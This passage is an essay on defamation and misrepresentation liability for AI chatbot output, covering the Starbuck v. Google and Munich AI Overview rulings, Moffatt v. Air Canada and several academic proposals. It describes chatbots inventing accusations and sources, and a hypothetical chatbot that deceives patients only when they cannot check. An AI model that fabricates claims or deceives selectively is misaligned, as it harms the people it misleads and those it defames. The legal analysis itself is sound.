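The court was right to distinguish knowing that mistakes will sometimes happen from knowing that a particular statement is false. Newspaper editors know that some of the stories they print will contain errors. But an editor can usually check a story before printing it, and the comparison with a publisher leaves open how much checking a company owes when it has automated the writing. The law professor Eric Goldman also points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard the court measured it against.

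The first reason would not apply to many other readers. Someone choosing a doctor may never have caught a chatbot inventing facts, and has no inside knowledge of the clinic. Inforrm, a media law blog, expects that as people rely on chatbots more, it will become harder to defend the assumption that users will not take generated statements as fact. It adds that Walters might also have lost in England, because claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation and the only person who read the statement did not believe it.

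### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, had better evidence of what the company knew. In December 2023 he complained on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent written complaints to Google's legal department.

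Starbuck then sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of them were true. Google had merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, and Starbuck uses the Bard episode only as evidence of what Google knew. Some news coverage, such as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), nevertheless describes the case as being about Bard.

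On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's defamation case against Google. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations, draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and ask whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google had agreed, for the purposes of its motion only, that a generated statement can be defamatory. The ruling therefore does not establish that Google defamed Starbuck or that an American company can be liable for what its chatbot generates.

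The parties accepted for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams said he might do so by showing that the letters to Google's legal department listed the falsehoods at issue and reached the staff responsible for policing its AI, and that those staff could have corrected the falsehoods but did nothing. Google objected that Starbuck had not disclosed what the letters said. Adams answered that Google had not produced them either, and that she could not assume the worst about their contents. She also declined to assume that the legal department was the wrong place to complain, since running an AI product takes a team.

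The contents of Starbuck's letters will matter a great deal. He sent them before the chatbots generated any of the 22 statements, so he could have identified those falsehoods only if the chatbots had produced similar ones earlier. If he complained only that Google's products defamed him, the letters still gave Google more notice than OpenAI had about Walters, because they concerned a particular person. But no one at Google would have learned from them that its chatbot would invent a shooting. The court has yet to decide how specific the company's knowledge must be.

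Starbuck alleged that the chatbots made up sources, which Adams also counted as support for actual malice because earlier courts had treated fabrication that way. The inference makes sense for a journalist, who can hardly invent a source without knowing it, but is much weaker for a language model. To prove actual malice, Starbuck would still have to show that a person at Google knew or suspected that the chatbots had invented sources.

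### A chatbot's confession

Starbuck cites output from Google's chatbot as evidence. He alleges that it contained admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the chatbot's statements about itself while rejecting its statements about him, and that manipulative prompts had probably produced the admissions.

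Adams did not dismiss the allegation. She thought it possible, on the record she had, that the system could review its own programming, had learned that Google designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but left it for discovery, when each side must give evidence to the other.

The chatbot's confession is weak evidence, mainly because the chatbot had no obvious source for what it admitted. It would need access to Google's usage records to count the users. Even if it could report its internal states accurately, which is doubtful, those would not include its developers' motives, since the same model could have resulted whether engineers chose the training data carelessly or maliciously. A chatbot could also easily generate a confession of political bias after a user accuses it of bias. Google's complaint of inconsistency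 is a weaker objection, because a witness who is wrong about one subject can be right about another.

Starbuck could investigate this in discovery. The prompts would show whether he had suggested the answer. His experts could ask the same product whether Google had designed it to defame a prominent liberal, and if it said yes again, neither answer would be strong evidence. Emails between the engineers would be far better evidence of what they intended. Adams had none of this evidence in July 2026, and Delaware's rules did not allow her to weigh probabilities.

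### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court ruled against Google without considering anyone's state of mind. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publishing company with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) saw an AI Overview that began "Yes". It stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying. Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche". The system had confused the publisher with other companies, and the article it listed as its first source did not mention the publisher.

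The publisher and a related company complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text. On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I (2026)) issued an injunction forbidding Google from repeating most of the claims.

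German law lets the victim of an unlawful interference demand that it stop, and the court noted that this right does not depend on fault. The outcome depended on whether Google was a direct interferer, which made the statements itself, or an indirect one, which only helped spread other people's statements. Earlier rulings had treated search engines as indirect interferers, so they had to act only once somebody told them about an obvious violation.

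The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the system and was the only party able to influence its algorithms. The court noted that if Google were not responsible for the text, the publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked pages instead, because the owners had never made the claims. Nickel thought responsibility might then lie "with nobody at all", and the court treated this as a reason to hold Google responsible.

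Google argued that users know not to trust generated text blindly and can check it through the links. LG München I compared the overview to a newspaper headline that readers can understand without opening the paper. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The court also found that nothing in the overview's text suggested it might be unreliable. The Georgia court had treated Riehl's awareness of such errors as a reason to rule for OpenAI, but Riehl was a single reader with unusual knowledge. LG München I considered how an unbiased and reasonable public would understand the text, and treated the speaker's intent as irrelevant.

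The absence of belief, which excuses the model in the five-step argument, counted against Google at one point in the case. The court classed some of the accusations as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But it gave this protection less weight because the overview expressed nobody's conviction and was produced by an algorithm that Google ran as a business. A human reviewer who sincerely believed the publisher was dishonest would have had a stronger claim to free speech.

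The ruling is narrower than Vetrugno (2026) suggests in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, which concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. Part of the court's reasoning was that people can use a search engine perfectly well without AI Overviews, which would not apply to a chatbot whose answers are the whole service. The case also concerned only an injunction, whereas damages under the same part of the German Civil Code require intent or negligence. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction, but German courts impose such fines only for culpable violations, so fault matters again when somebody tries to enforce the order.

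The court also left open whether a company must check a generated statement before anyone complains. It thought the duty might begin only with a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. If the duty does begin only then, the person choosing a doctor could read the false sentence about the clinic before the operator had to check it.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has announced an appeal. No decision on it appears to have been published by early December 2026. Vetrugno lists related rulings from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamburg court applied personality rights to a statement that a chatbot had made up, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. According to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*, however, a Berlin court rejected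 trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results about imitation perfumes. The court based that decision on trademark law and on whether the parties were competitors, so it does not contradict the Munich court's view of whose statement an overview is.

An American business with a similar complaint would find it harder to win damages. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview. The company alleges that the overview contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Unlike Walters, Wolf River claims a real loss. But to win damages under American law, it must show some fault on Google's part, as well as that the statement was false and was Google's own.

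### Bad advice to a customer

A false sentence about the clinic's licence could also harm people who believe it, since they might pay more for treatment elsewhere. Löhr argued that speakers owe an explanation to the people they address, and the law has a separate claim for such people, called negligent misrepresentation. Claimants must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently gave them false or misleading information, and that they suffered a loss because they reasonably relied on it.

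In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt brought a claim of negligent misrepresentation against the airline. Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly answered that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

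The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal did not need to find out what the chatbot represented as true or how it worked. Air Canada had provided no information about the technology, so the case may not have involved a language model.

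*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple and would apply to many companies that use chatbots to serve customers. The reasoning is harder to apply to the person choosing a doctor. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service and its chatbot was describing the terms. A company offering a general chatbot has no such connection with the clinic, and may have warned its users not to rely on the answers.

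### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a general rule for such cases in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many laws make liability depend on intent. If AI systems have no intentions, a company could escape these laws by having a program do an employee's work. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards, based on whether conduct was reasonable and what its foreseeable consequences were. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the systems would have to meet these standards, since the systems act on their behalf.

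The actual malice rule in defamation law exists to protect people who might otherwise keep quiet about public affairs for fear of being sued. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin think it is better compared to a product with a defective design than to a careless journalist. A court would ask whether the company could have reduced the risk of false accusations at a reasonable cost, for example by blocking a falsehood after a complaint. A plaintiff such as Starbuck would not have to prove that an engineer knew a particular accusation was false.

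The threat of liability can discourage a company from allowing speech, even if it cannot discourage a program from producing it. A company that might have to pay for every negligent error about a politician could make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians. Readers would then lose accurate information along with the false. The actual malice rule protects public debate for their sake as well as for the speaker's. The Georgia court had a similar concern when it refused to adopt a standard that would make every chatbot operator liable for its chatbot's mistakes.

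Ayres and Balkin can answer that reasonable care does not require perfection. A court can weigh the loss of useful answers when it evaluates a precaution, and blocking a known falsehood about one person deprives readers of nothing useful. This answer is persuasive for reported errors but less so for new ones, because juries would have to judge afterward how much testing was enough, and a cautious company might not want to take that risk.

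The proposal to hold companies to a standard of reasonable care does not depend on the claim that AI systems lack intentions. Drivers have intentions, and courts still judge whether they drove with reasonable care. If later experiments showed that some models mislead people on purpose, a company could still be negligent for releasing them. But a standard of care alone does not distinguish a model that gets facts wrong from one that selects falsehoods because its readers will believe them.

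### Treating a system's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026) would preserve that distinction in some cases by treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes. A court can do this without deciding whether the system has a mind, much as it can attribute an employee's knowledge to a company without believing that the company thinks.

Fraud shows why it might be useful to treat a chatbot's conduct as intentional. A claim for fraud normally requires that the defendant knew a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant the victim to rely on it. Suppose the rival clinic's chatbot has learned to tell patients about a lost licence only when they have no way of checking. If nobody at the rival clinic knows, the patients may be able to prove negligence but not fraud. Courts are much more willing to let a company's terms of use exclude liability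 for negligence than for fraud. If the law treated the chatbot's conduct as intentional, the rival clinic could not rely on a disclaimer that would not cover a dishonest salesperson.

But the law punishes intentional wrongs more severely partly because the wrongdoer deserves it, and in this example nobody at the rival clinic chose to deceive anyone. The clinic would pay damages for a state of mind that no person had, which the rule from *Sullivan* prevents in libel cases. If the aim is to stop companies from profiting when their systems mislead people, legislators could forbid the disclaimers or increase the damages. Calling the chatbot's conduct intentional could also encourage people to blame it instead of its owner, as Air Canada seems to have hoped.

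Proof would also be difficult. To test whether the model's output depended on what the reader knew, a court would need the version that produced the statement, which the company may have replaced months before the trial. A court can at least question the same person when the defendant is human.

The proposal would be more useful if a company had no people whose state of mind a court could examine. Such companies may soon exist. Claims Journal reports that less than two weeks before the *Starbuck* ruling, Delaware officials presented a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. If such a firm operated the chatbot that produced the sentence about the clinic, there might be no employee who had read the clinic's complaint and could have known the sentence was false. A court that insisted on tracing actual malice to a person could then never find it, however many complaints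 the firm had received.
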